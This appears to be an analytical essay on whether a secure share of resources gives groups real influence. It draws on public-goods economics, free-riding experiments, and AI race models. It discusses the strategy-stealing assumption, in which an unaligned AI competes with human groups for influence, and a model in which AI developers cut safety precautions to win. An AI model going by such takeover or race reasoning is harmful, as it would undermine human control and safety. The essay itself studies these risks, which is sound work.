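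Their definition allows for a prosperous population with no say over its direction. Suppose that each of the ten groups grows from 10 units to 20, while an automated procedure that none of them can amend sets the common laws and the pace of technological change. The groups' holdings have doubled, their shares are the same, and they may like the results. But no coalition, even of all ten groups, can secure a different law, and their extra wealth doesn't help unless the procedure responds to money.

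In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including David Duvenaud, study disempowerment at a more personal level. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that a conversation could have such effects. The most common severe risk was distortion of a user's picture of reality, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average.

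Situational disempowerment is largely independent of steering. A prisoner who sees her situation clearly and acts on her own values isn't situationally disempowered, though she can't change the law that holds her. A ruler can steer a country towards something that a flatterer taught him to want. Effectivity doesn't capture the ruler's problem because it covers only what a coalition can bring about, not where its wishes come from. Chin and colleagues include goal-setting in their definition of control, so they can describe the problem.

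### Two readings of the strategy-stealing assumption

The strategy-stealing assumption is similarly ambiguous. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai, a frequent participant in AI alignment debates, pointed out that people use the phrase in two senses. The narrow sense is that a group of humans can capture about as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI of similar size. The broad sense adds that the universe and human values are such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome.

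Christiano's essay states the narrow version. In the comments, he explained that he might defend an AI design by arguing that it would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. Wei Dai guessed that this argument required the broad version. He said that people, sometimes including himself, slid between the two versions, and suggested giving them different names. He also noticed a third use of the phrase, as a name for the research goal of making the narrow version true. That goal is worth pursuing only if achieving it would get people most of what they really want. Christiano agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

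The two versions can diverge even when nobody loses a contest. People may invest little in the distant future because they care little about it now. Wei Dai worried that they might, on reflection, wish they had cared more, and that much of the universe's potential value could be lost by then. Christiano replied that he was also worried about people who don't understand or care about the long run, and about AI giving them new opportunities to "mess it up".

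The word "influence" makes the two versions easy to confuse. If it means resources, stable shares are evidence that people have kept their influence, but showing that they can affect what happens takes more argument. If it means the ability to affect what happens, a stable share isn't enough to keep it, as the example of Ben's 49 per cent shows.

### The argument in four premises

A defender of share preservation can fill this gap by stating the missing steps. The complete argument has four premises:

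1. Each group's share persists.
2. Keeping the shares stable does not consume the total.
3. Each group can buy what it values from its own holdings.
4. Where it can't, the groups reach efficient bargains in which each group's wishes count in proportion to its share.

The conclusion is that each group's say in what happens to society is proportional to its share. The first two premises concern the private allotments, and the last two connect those allotments to everything a group cares about. Together they make a reasonable case. For example, a group with 10 units buys what it can with them, and its wishes count for a tenth in decisions about the climate or shared laws.

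Even then, a single group can't steer in the strict sense, because it can't secure any particular climate if the other nine oppose it. The ten groups steer together, and each has a proportionate influence on the outcome.

If the first premise fails, a group might fall from 10 units to 2. It can then buy less for itself, and its wishes count for a fiftieth instead of a tenth in any bargain. Strategy-stealing, in the narrow sense, is supposed to prevent this loss. The rest of the argument still works, but gives the group a much smaller say.

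The second premise can fail without changing anyone's share. Suppose ten groups have 10 units each, and each uses up 6 guarding against the others. Each has 4 left, which is still a tenth of the remaining 40. Each group keeps the same weight in a bargain, but it can no longer build a research institute that requires 5 units.

The third premise is certainly false for some things, since no group can buy a global temperature with 10 units. This is not a problem as long as the fourth premise holds, but a group depends more on that premise the more it cares about collective variables.

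The fourth premise contains two claims, and either can fail on its own. The groups may not reach an efficient bargain, like the two villages that overfish their lake.

Groups may also reach an efficient result that doesn't reflect their shares. Suppose the pace of change can be anything from 0 to 10, and seven groups want 10 while three want 0. A compromise in proportion to shares might set the pace at 7. A majority vote would set it at 10, and the three groups' 30 per cent share would have no effect. That result is also efficient, because any slower pace would make the seven groups worse off unless the other three could pay them enough to accept it.

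The seven groups that could change the result lose nothing from the vote, so Carlsmith's reason for hope, that everyone would welcome a way out of a shared loss, doesn't apply here.

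## Shared goods that no group can secure with its own share

The third premise of the argument for share preservation is that each group can buy what it values from its own holdings. A group can buy bread and houses this way, but no group can afford enough of a shared good alone, such as flood defences on a coast where all ten groups live. The groups could still fund such goods together if each could rely on the others to pay their part. Economists have been modelling whether people pay their part since the 1950s, and their models show fairly exactly how much a group with a secure share can lose.

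### How much of a shared good is enough

The usual test, which comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 analysis, is whether many people can use a good at once without leaving less for each other. Flood defences meet this test, but the fish in the two villages' lake do not, because nobody else can eat a fish that one village has caught.

A person deciding whether to buy another loaf only has to ask whether it is worth the price to her. Another metre of sea wall benefits everybody behind it, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition is that the amount of a shared good is efficient when

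The amounts that the ten groups would each give up for one more unit add up to the cost of that unit.

If the sum is greater than the cost, the groups could divide the cost of another unit so that all of them gained.

A good that people either get or don't get is worth providing if its total value exceeds its cost. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Its total value to them is 200, so it is worth building, and if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays for it all, Bob gains 100, and if Bob pays for it all, he loses 50. As on the lake, each does better by not contributing, and the station doesn't get built.

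Asking people what the station is worth to them may not help. Samuelson, quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), warned that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" by pretending to want the good less than he does. Economists have since designed procedures that reward honest answers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these require large payments or waste resources.

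### Ten groups and their flood defences

Suppose that the ten groups each have 10 units and can spend them on private use or on flood defences. Let *x* be what a group keeps for private use and *G* the total that all the groups spend on defences. Each group's satisfaction is

ln *x* + ln *G*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula means that any doubling of private use adds the same satisfaction, and so does any doubling of the defences. One more unit of private use is then worth 1/*x*, and one more unit of defences is worth 1/*G*.

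A group that decides alone, taking the others' contributions as given, moves units into defences until the two values are equal, which happens when *x* = *G*. All ten groups reason the same way, so together they keep 10*G* and spend *G* on defences. These add up to 100 units, so *G* is 100/11, or about 9.1.

Samuelson's condition gives a very different answer. One more unit of defences is worth 1/*G* to each of the ten groups, so the amount is efficient when 10/*G* = 1/*x*. If the groups contribute equally, each keeps 5 units and gives 5, so *G* is 50.

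| | Each group gives | Each group keeps | Total spent on defences | Each group's share of private holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acting separately** | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10% |
| **Efficient amount** | 5 | 5 | 50 | 10% |

The loss is large even though each group's share is a tenth in both cases. With defences at 9.1 units, a group would need 27.5 units of private holdings, almost three times what it started with, to be as well off as in the efficient case.

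A public-spirited group can do little about this alone. If one group gives 5 units instead of 0.9, the other nine give less in response, and total spending rises only from 9.1 to 9.5. If it gives everything, the others stop contributing, and the total is 10. Five groups would have to give all their resources to guarantee 50 units of defences whatever the others do.

Dividing the same wealth among more owners makes the shortfall worse. If *n* equal groups hold the 100 units and act separately, they spend a total of 100/(*n* + 1) on defences. A single owner would spend 50, two would spend 33.3, and a hundred would spend only about 1, while the efficient amount is 50 in every case. A society of a hundred small groups with perfectly secure shares would therefore have almost no flood defences unless the groups found a way to act together.

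### When a larger share makes no difference

If half a unit passes from one of the ten groups to another, leaving them with 9.5 and 10.5, the first group cuts its contribution by half a unit and the second raises its own by the same amount. Both still keep 9.1 for private use and the defences don't change, so the first group is exactly as well off as before, despite losing a twentieth of its wealth.

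This is the *neutrality theorem*, which Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved without assuming that people have the same tastes. The proof rests on the fact that a contributor's private spending depends only on prices and on the total amount of the shared good. In the example, it is equal to *G*. Adding up everybody's budget gives

total resources = *G* + the sum of all private spending.

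Once prices are fixed, the right side of the equation depends only on *G*, so total resources determine *G* regardless of how people divide them.

Warr's result requires a single shared good that people pay for voluntarily. Everyone whose wealth changes must already have been contributing, and nobody can lose more than they had been giving. In the example, the last condition limits a group's loss to 0.9 units. A group that loses no more than this ends up as well off as if it had kept its full tenth.

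Larger transfers do have an effect because they change who contributes, as *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed. Suppose nine of the groups each lose 5 units to the tenth, which then has 55. The rich group spends 27.5 units on defences and the nine poor ones spend nothing. Each poor group now has half its former wealth but defences three times as strong, and by the formula it is better off than when all ten had equal wealth and acted separately.

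This odd result isn't peculiar to these numbers. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review work showing that, with three or more people, transfers from non-contributors to contributors can benefit everybody, and that an equal distribution doesn't maximise total welfare in this model. Still, the nine groups would have done much better by keeping their 10 units and giving 5 each. Their gain also depends entirely on the rich group's wanting flood defences, so in Barry's terms they are lucky. They would lose that gain if the rich group moved inland.

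### How far to trust the model

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the model behind the neutrality theorem, the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. Real charities have many donors, so he concluded that the model had little if any predictive power.

His later paper, *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990), adds a motive that the model leaves out. People may enjoy the act of giving, which Andreoni calls a warm glow, as well as want the good to exist. Such a donor doesn't treat somebody else's gift as a perfect substitute for her own. Moving money to more altruistic people then increases total giving, and a government grant no longer reduces private gifts dollar for dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies of American public radio that support the second prediction,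 finding that each dollar of government money reduced private donations by only 12 to 19 cents.

Two further exceptions look important for groups this large. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails if contributors consider how their giving changes the prices of private goods, as the owner of a tenth of the world probably would. According to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, it can also fail if people don't know each other's incomes. Redistribution may then raise or lower the total, even if the same people keep contributing.

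*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers unexpectedly moved income between members of a group. As Warr's theorem implies, the total contribution didn't change. But individuals adjusted their giving by less than the theory predicts, and poorer participants gave more than self-interest would explain, by a larger margin than richer ones did.

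These objections weaken the claim that small changes in wealth have no effect at all. They do less to weaken the claim that separate contributors give too little, which requires only that each contributor puts some weight on what she gives up and ignores part of the benefit to others. However, a strong enough warm glow could make up the shortfall. If each of the ten groups cared about its own gift rather than the total, and gave half its resources on principle, together they would reach 50 units without any agreement.

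### Paying for a shared good can change the shares

In the cases so far, every group has contributed the same amount or had enough resources to do so. When groups' holdings are very unequal, shared goods can also undermine the first premise, that each group's share persists.

Suppose there are only two groups, one with 80 units and one with 20, and both value private use and flood defences as before. The larger group spends 40 on defences and keeps 40. The smaller group now has 40 units of defences and 20 for private use. It values another private unit twice as much as another unit of defences, so it contributes nothing. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) describe the general pattern, in which a member who is poor enough contributes nothing and the richer member provides the good alone.

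| | Starts with | Pays | Keeps | Share at the start | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger group** | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 66.7% |
| **Smaller group** | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 33.3% |

The larger group has lost a sixth of its share, though nobody has stolen anything or invested badly. It made the best choice available, given that the smaller group won't contribute.

The larger group can keep losing share in later rounds. If both groups double what they have left, to 80 and 40, and the defences wear out and need replacing, the larger group again spends 40 and the smaller again spends nothing, which leaves each with 40. In two rounds the larger group has gone from four fifths of the wealth to half, although both groups' investments grew at the same rate. This assumes that each group considers one round at a time. A larger group that looked further ahead might let the defences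 decay for a while to make the smaller one pay.

The economist Mancur Olson described this tendency in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The quotation marks are his, and they are apt because the small members may do nothing except decline to pay for something they would get anyway. Economists have applied the same reasoning to military alliances, in which a large member's spending also protects its smaller allies.

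In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this is a problem for the assumption. Taylor's theorem covers contests with a fixed total, but the total in the real world isn't fixed. A small group has less reason than a large one to contribute to shared goods but benefits just as much from them, so it may end up with a disproportionate share of resources if it refuses to contribute. One of his examples of a shared good is not increasing the probability of human extinction. In Christiano's example, the unaligned AI could leave the 99 human groups to spend their resources on avoiding catastrophes that would destroy it too.

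The humans could try to copy this strategy, as they should under the assumption. Any one of the 99 groups can refuse to pay and still keep up with the AI if the others keep paying. But if all of them refuse, they protect their relative share but lose the shared good, as the two villages do when both overfish.

### Moral aims that many people share

Shared goods include more than things like sea walls and clean air. People also care about matters that don't affect them personally, such as whether strangers are hungry or whether a species survives. If a thousand people want hunger to end, all of them benefit when it does, including those who gave nothing towards ending it.

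*Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) illustrates this with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants combined, so he cares a millionth as much about any one of them. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. Giving a dollar to a peasant is therefore worth only a cent to the noble, and he keeps it. If all thousand nobles give a dollar each, it still costs him only a dollar, but the result is worth ten dollars to him.

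So every noble would like all the nobles to give, but none gives. Christiano writes that they would prefer a 90 per cent tax to none, and a reader's comment on *Moral public goods* derives a formula that produces the same figure. On these numbers, 90 per cent is the highest rate they would accept, since it leaves them no better off than no redistribution would. They would most like a rate of about 45 per cent, which makes the nobles' combined income equal to the peasants'. For real societies, Christiano recommends something like 50 per cent, or perhaps 30 or 70.

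The example works across a wide range of concern for the peasants, although another reader suspected that it requires nobles who are just charitable enough to support redistribution but not quite charitable enough to give alone. A noble would have to care about the peasants a hundred times more than he does in the example before he gave alone, but he would favour joint giving even if he cared almost ten times less. These two levels differ by a factor of a thousand, the number of nobles, so the range would be wider in a larger society.

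A better objection is that people may care less about ending poverty than this explanation requires. Perhaps donors mainly want to be seen as good people, a version of Andreoni's warm glow. One reader asked why governments negotiate over pollution and arms control but make so little comparable effort on foreign aid, if their citizens really want poverty to end. The reader later conceded having overlooked the World Bank and an international target for aid. Weak efforts on aid are hard to interpret anyway, because people who cared a good deal but couldn't coordinate would also give little.

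Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to a distant future in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. She values the simulations a thousand times as much per unit of resources, so if the owners decide separately, they all choose simulations. If they all chose civilisations instead, each would get a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, and would be a thousand times better off by her own standards.

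Every owner in this story has total control of a secure share, yet together they waste nearly all the value they could have had. Forethought also compares one owner of everything with many owners who act together and many who act separately. For a broad family of preferences, in which each further unit of any good matters less than the last, owners who act separately spend the least on shared aims.

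The conclusion depends on people's preferences. Some people may give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes regardless of what it achieves, in which case coordination would not change how much they give. Forethought thinks this fits much of today's behaviour, since people who learn that a charity does enormous good per dollar rarely give it more. Coordination is also not always desirable, because a popular aim can be worthless or cruel.

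### What people do in experiments

Economists have often tested the models' assumption that people free-ride whenever it pays. In a typical *public goods game*, ten students receive €10 each and secretly decide how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everybody gives everything, each ends up with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the others give everything gets €28. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions typically total 40 to 60 per cent of the best possible amount, far more than selfish players would give. Contributions fall when the students play repeatedly, though never quite to zero, and rise when they can talk face to face.

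Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) investigated why contributions to a common fund fall over repeated rounds in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. In their experiment, 140 students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Each token put in the common fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. In one part of the experiment, participants filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. In another, they played ten rounds with changing partners and guessed what the others would give.

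The tables showed that 55 per cent were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more if others gave more, and 23 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Another 12 per cent gave more as others did, up to a point, and then gave less, and the rest fitted no pattern. Over the ten rounds, contributions fell in all six sessions.

Fischbacher and Gächter found that contributions in these experiments would fall even without free riders to discourage everyone else. Conditional cooperators are common, but most of them want to give slightly less than the others do. If everybody gives nine tenths of what the others gave in the previous round, an average of 10 tokens in the first round falls to about 4 by the tenth.

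Punishment can reverse the decline. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) used the same payoffs but let participants see what each member of their group had given and then pay to reduce another member's earnings. Taking the first 10 per cent cost the punisher one token, and taking everything cost 30. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds. Others changed every round, so a punisher would almost never meet the same people again, and a selfish person would never pay to punish them.

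Many participants paid to punish others anyway, and the people who gave least were punished most. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of participants gave nothing in the final round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of what people had. In groups that kept the same members, 82.5 per cent of participants gave all 20 tokens in the final round.

This is encouraging for the ten groups, with some reservations. The experimenters told everyone accurately how much each person had given, and provided a way to punish free riders that they could not escape. Punishments were also simultaneous and anonymous, so nobody could retaliate in kind within the round. A group that punished a neighbour by cutting off trade would have none of these guarantees. The students were also dividing small sums, and a group asked for half of everything it owns might behave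 more like the selfish player in the model.

### Lighthouses, clubs and large owners

Private owners have nevertheless paid for many shared goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the economist Ronald Coase's study of British lighthouses, in which ports often collected a fee for the lights from every ship that called. John Stuart Mill had argued that nobody would build a lighthouse for profit because its owner can't charge ships at sea, but ships also need harbours, where ports can charge them. Shopping centres similarly recover the cost of their streets and security through what people buy there. If one of the ten groups owned the only harbour on the coast, it might pay for the flood defences out of harbour fees.

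Other goods stop being shared once somebody finds a way to exclude people. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to any radio broadcast, but broadcasters can now encrypt the signal and sell access. Economists use the term *club goods* for goods that many people can enjoy at once but that owners can keep from outsiders. Several groups with similar tastes could form a club to run hospitals or a research library for their members. The third premise is therefore true of more things than it may first seem, and technology may extend the list.

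However, clubs can't provide some goods, because they can't limit the benefits to paying members. If hunger ended, everyone who wanted it to end would get that result, whether or not they had paid. The same is true of the planet's average temperature.

Some goods are useless until spending reaches a certain level, which makes them easier to fund. Suppose a sea wall costs 50 units and half a wall is no better than none. If nine groups have promised 5 units each, the tenth knows that the wall depends on its contribution, so it has good reason to pay. List and Lucking-Riley (2002) cite theory and experiments in which such goods reach the efficient level if contributors are refunded when the total falls short. But many shared goods have no such level. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air helps slightly, and no single contribution determines whether the effort succeeds.

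The remaining reply is that one owner may be rich enough, and keen enough, to provide a good alone. In the example of two groups, the one with 80 units provided 40 of the 50 units that would have been efficient, which was much closer to the efficient amount than ten equal groups came. This is probably the most practical of the replies, but it depends on concentrated wealth, so it doesn't help a society of equal groups whose shares never change.

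It also lets the largest owner choose which goods to provide. Cornes and Itaya (2004) found in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* that voluntary contributions to several shared goods typically produce the wrong mix as well as too little overall. If the larger group wants sea walls and the smaller one wants clean rivers, the coast may get excellent walls while its rivers stay dirty. The smaller group can spend its own 20 units on cleaning them, but if that isn't enough, it has to persuade the larger group to care about rivers.

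## The pace and direction of technological change

A group that wants cleaner rivers can make some progress alone by paying to clean part of one. Slowing technological change alone is harder, because a group that stops inventing things doesn't stop the other nine groups from inventing them. If they develop a new weapon, or a machine that does the work the group's members used to sell, the group has to live with it.

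The pace of technological change and its direction, meaning which inventions arrive and in what order, are collective outcomes because the most advanced technology in existence at any date is the same for everybody. Once nuclear weapons exist, for example, they exist for every group. A group can still choose which technologies it uses. Its members can farm with horses on their own land if they dislike machines, but that choice won't protect them from a neighbour's drones.

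Suppose the pace of technological change can be anything from 0 to 10, and nine groups choose 2 while the tenth chooses 8. If inventions spread, everyone lives with a pace of 8, even though the nine groups agree on 2 and hold 90 of the 100 units of resources.

### Best efforts and weakest links

With flood defences, each group's contribution added to everyone else's. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this rule with two others. Under the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. This applies when each landowner on a low island maintains her own stretch of dike, because the sea comes in at the lowest point. Under the *best-shot* rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

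The economist Scott Barrett sorted international problems in a similar way in a 2007 book. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of that book (Anomaly, 2009), gives some of his examples. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Polio disappears only if every country eliminates it. Protecting the ozone layer depends on the combined efforts of nearly all countries.

The same ten choices lead to very different results under the three rules.

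| How the groups' choices combine | Example | Result if nine groups choose 2 and one chooses 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the average | Pollution of the air | 2.6 |
| Everyone gets the highest | The most advanced technology | 8 |
| Everyone gets the lowest | Protection from a dike | 2 |

Speed is therefore a best-shot good for people who want it, since one fast group can provide it for all. Slowness is a weakest-link good. If *p*₁ to *p*₁₀ are the paces that the groups choose, and a group's restraint is 10 minus its pace, then

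restraint of the whole society = 10 − max(*p*₁, …, *p*₁₀) = min(10 − *p*₁, …, 10 − *p*₁₀).

Any single group can secure a pace of at least 8, but only all ten together can secure a pace of 2 or less.

Hirshleifer's main result seems encouraging for anyone who wants a slowdown. He found that people tend to provide less than the efficient amount of an ordinary shared good, and that the shortfall tends to be smaller for a weakest-link good and larger for a best-shot good. An islander who neglects her stretch of dike floods her own house, so she can't leave the work to her neighbours. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments that strongly confirmed these predictions. If all ten groups want a slower pace and none would gain by going faster alone, each has a good reason to hold back as long as it expects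 the others to do so.

But hardly any islander wants a flood, whereas a group may well want to be first with a new technology. One such group is enough to spoil the result. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports laboratory experiments on goods that require contributions to reach a certain level. In these experiments, not knowing the level was particularly damaging under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for one person's low contribution. A slowdown in AI would have this problem too, because nobody knows what pace would be slow enough to be safe.

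The highest-pace rule is also a simplification. One group with 10 units can't invent as quickly alone as ten groups with 100 units between them. It would lose the others' discoveries, and perhaps their customers and spare parts. If the other nine groups stopped, they would probably gain some time. Barrett gives "mutual restraint" its own chapter, apart from the three kinds of effort, which seems sensible because holding back takes no effort. Restraint is hard because of what a country gives up and what it fears others will do.

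### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, where being first matters a great deal. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

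A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 4, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is four times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

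The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

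*s* = μ/(*en*).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

For ten groups with μ at 4 and enmity at 1, *s* is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Yet no group has gained an advantage, because each still has the same one-in-ten chance of winning as when all took full precautions. Each group's expected value has dropped from 0.1 to 0.04, so all ten would prefer that everyone take full precautions. As on the lake, anyone who tracked only the groups' relative positions would miss this loss.

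Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care than weak ones. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but how much care it takes depends on how close the runner-up is. When enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the runner-up could overtake a leader with a safety level of 0.5 by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would prefer that to losing. So the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions at all.

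Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 4:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **10 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 34% | 44% |
| **10 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 64% | 65% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, partly because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. The race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, though one might expect that knowledge to make them behave more sensibly.

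Some of the other patterns have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can be slightly safer than letting each team know only its own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can reduce the risk. With μ at 8 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

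The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model has one prize and one moment of victory, and it treats precautions purely as a handicap. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, pointed out that AI assistants have to be fairly safe and well behaved to be good products, so developers have commercial reasons to work on safety. The model also leaves out the resources wasted in a race, which are a separate loss. The basic reason for cutting corners, that a team keeps all of the advantage but shares the danger with everyone else, seems the part most likely to hold in a more realistic model.

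Every player in the model is competing to build AI, but most people in the real world are not, so they would suffer the disaster without having chosen any level of safety.

### How competition selects technologies

The idea of a technology race assumes that the competitors want the technology. Dafoe has a broader explanation, which also covers groups that might have preferred to do without it. Dafoe argued that military and economic competition pushes groups to adopt a new technology, because if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. This was a reply to the view, sometimes expressed by historians, that a new technology only gives people an option they are free to decline.

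His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. By his account, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Some historians doubt that guns disappeared so completely. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. A revolution followed, and within decades Japan had become an industrial and military power. Japan could choose its own technology only while foreigners were unable or unwilling to interfere.

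*Technological determinism* is the idea that technology shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Many historians and sociologists reject it because, when they study an invention closely, they find people arguing, making mistakes and choosing among several designs. Dafoe thinks both sides describe something real, but at different scales. In his view, people decide a great deal in any given workshop or year, but over centuries competition removes many of the choices that put their makers at a disadvantage. He grants that military competition has weakened in modern times, but thinks fear of falling behind a rival still moves governments. The blogger criticalmaas is less convinced. In *No True Scotland*, he collects cases of premodern societies that took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths were workable than people tend to assume.

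Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, applies similar reasoning to the direction of history as a whole. He describes an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied doesn't count. His historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

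Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid undesirable practices that give an advantage. Many separate states could agree to forbid them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean may once have had this kind of safety, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of these conditions, it is at least as probable as the failure of all three. Someone who thinks each condition has an even chance of coming about if the others haven't must put the probability of an evolutionary future at one eighth or more.

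This reasoning can't establish that an evolutionary future is likely, since anyone confident in even one way of escaping it will estimate a low probability. Assadi notes that many practices survive today even though they put people at a competitive disadvantage, such as heavy restrictions on nuclear power, an example he admits is controversial. He suspects that the freedom to keep such practices may depend on unusual wealth, and on technology changing too quickly for competition to weed out inefficient customs.

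Dafoe's account also complicates the argument that each group can keep its share. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, a group can keep up with its rivals by copying whatever works for them. When slow groups copy the fastest one, they also adopt its pace. A group that has to copy to keep its 10 units may therefore have to choose between its share and the pace it wants.

In the example of the ten groups, the shares are safe whatever anyone does, so a group could refuse a technology without becoming poorer. This is close to the defensive advantage Assadi describes, and it would remove much of the pressure. Its neighbours' inventions would still affect the group by changing the climate, the common culture and how easily somebody could cause a catastrophe.

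### Changing the order of inventions

Because slowing everyone down is so hard, some people try instead to change the order in which inventions arrive, which they call *differential technology development*. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen. The world will go five years without protection. Delaying the danger by five years may require all ten groups to slow down, but bringing the defence forward by five years might take only one group with enough money and good scientists.

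Dafoe illustrated the idea with seat belts, which people could in principle have invented before cars. Other examples are a vaccine prepared before an outbreak and cheap solar power that arrives early enough to make coal unattractive. For races, Armstrong and his colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage, which amounts to raising μ in their model.

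A secure share helps somewhat here. A group can spend its 10 units on inventing the seat belt without asking anybody, and the invention can spread to other groups as easily as the car did. But the group can't make the others wear seat belts. Protective inventions are also best-shot goods, which Hirshleifer expected people to neglect more than any other kind, because each group would rather have another group fund the research.

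Dafoe considers the idea very important but gave several reasons to doubt that it often works. Somebody has to find two feasible technological paths, which is hard enough that a person who could do it reliably might get rich. They then have to predict where each path leads, including inventions nobody has thought of yet. The work also achieves little if the market would soon have done it anyway. For example, researchers concerned about AI safety helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Dafoe suggested that without any investment in safety, commercial developers might have arrived at such methods about two years later. He still thinks safety research is a very good bet, especially research on problems that won't affect today's products but could matter in more powerful systems.

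### When countries have held back

People have sometimes declined to use a technology for reasons other than cost. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court imprisoned him the following year. One scientist was enough to break the restraint, which fits the weakest-link rule, but not many others followed. Human cloning is a similar case. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on it, even though no world authority could force them to.

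These cases show that competition doesn't push every possible technology into use. But restraint was fairly easy in them, because a country that edited embryos would wait about twenty years for any advantage and might never get one. Dafoe's account predicts restraint in such circumstances. Strong evidence against it would have to come from restraint over a technology that promised a large, early advantage.

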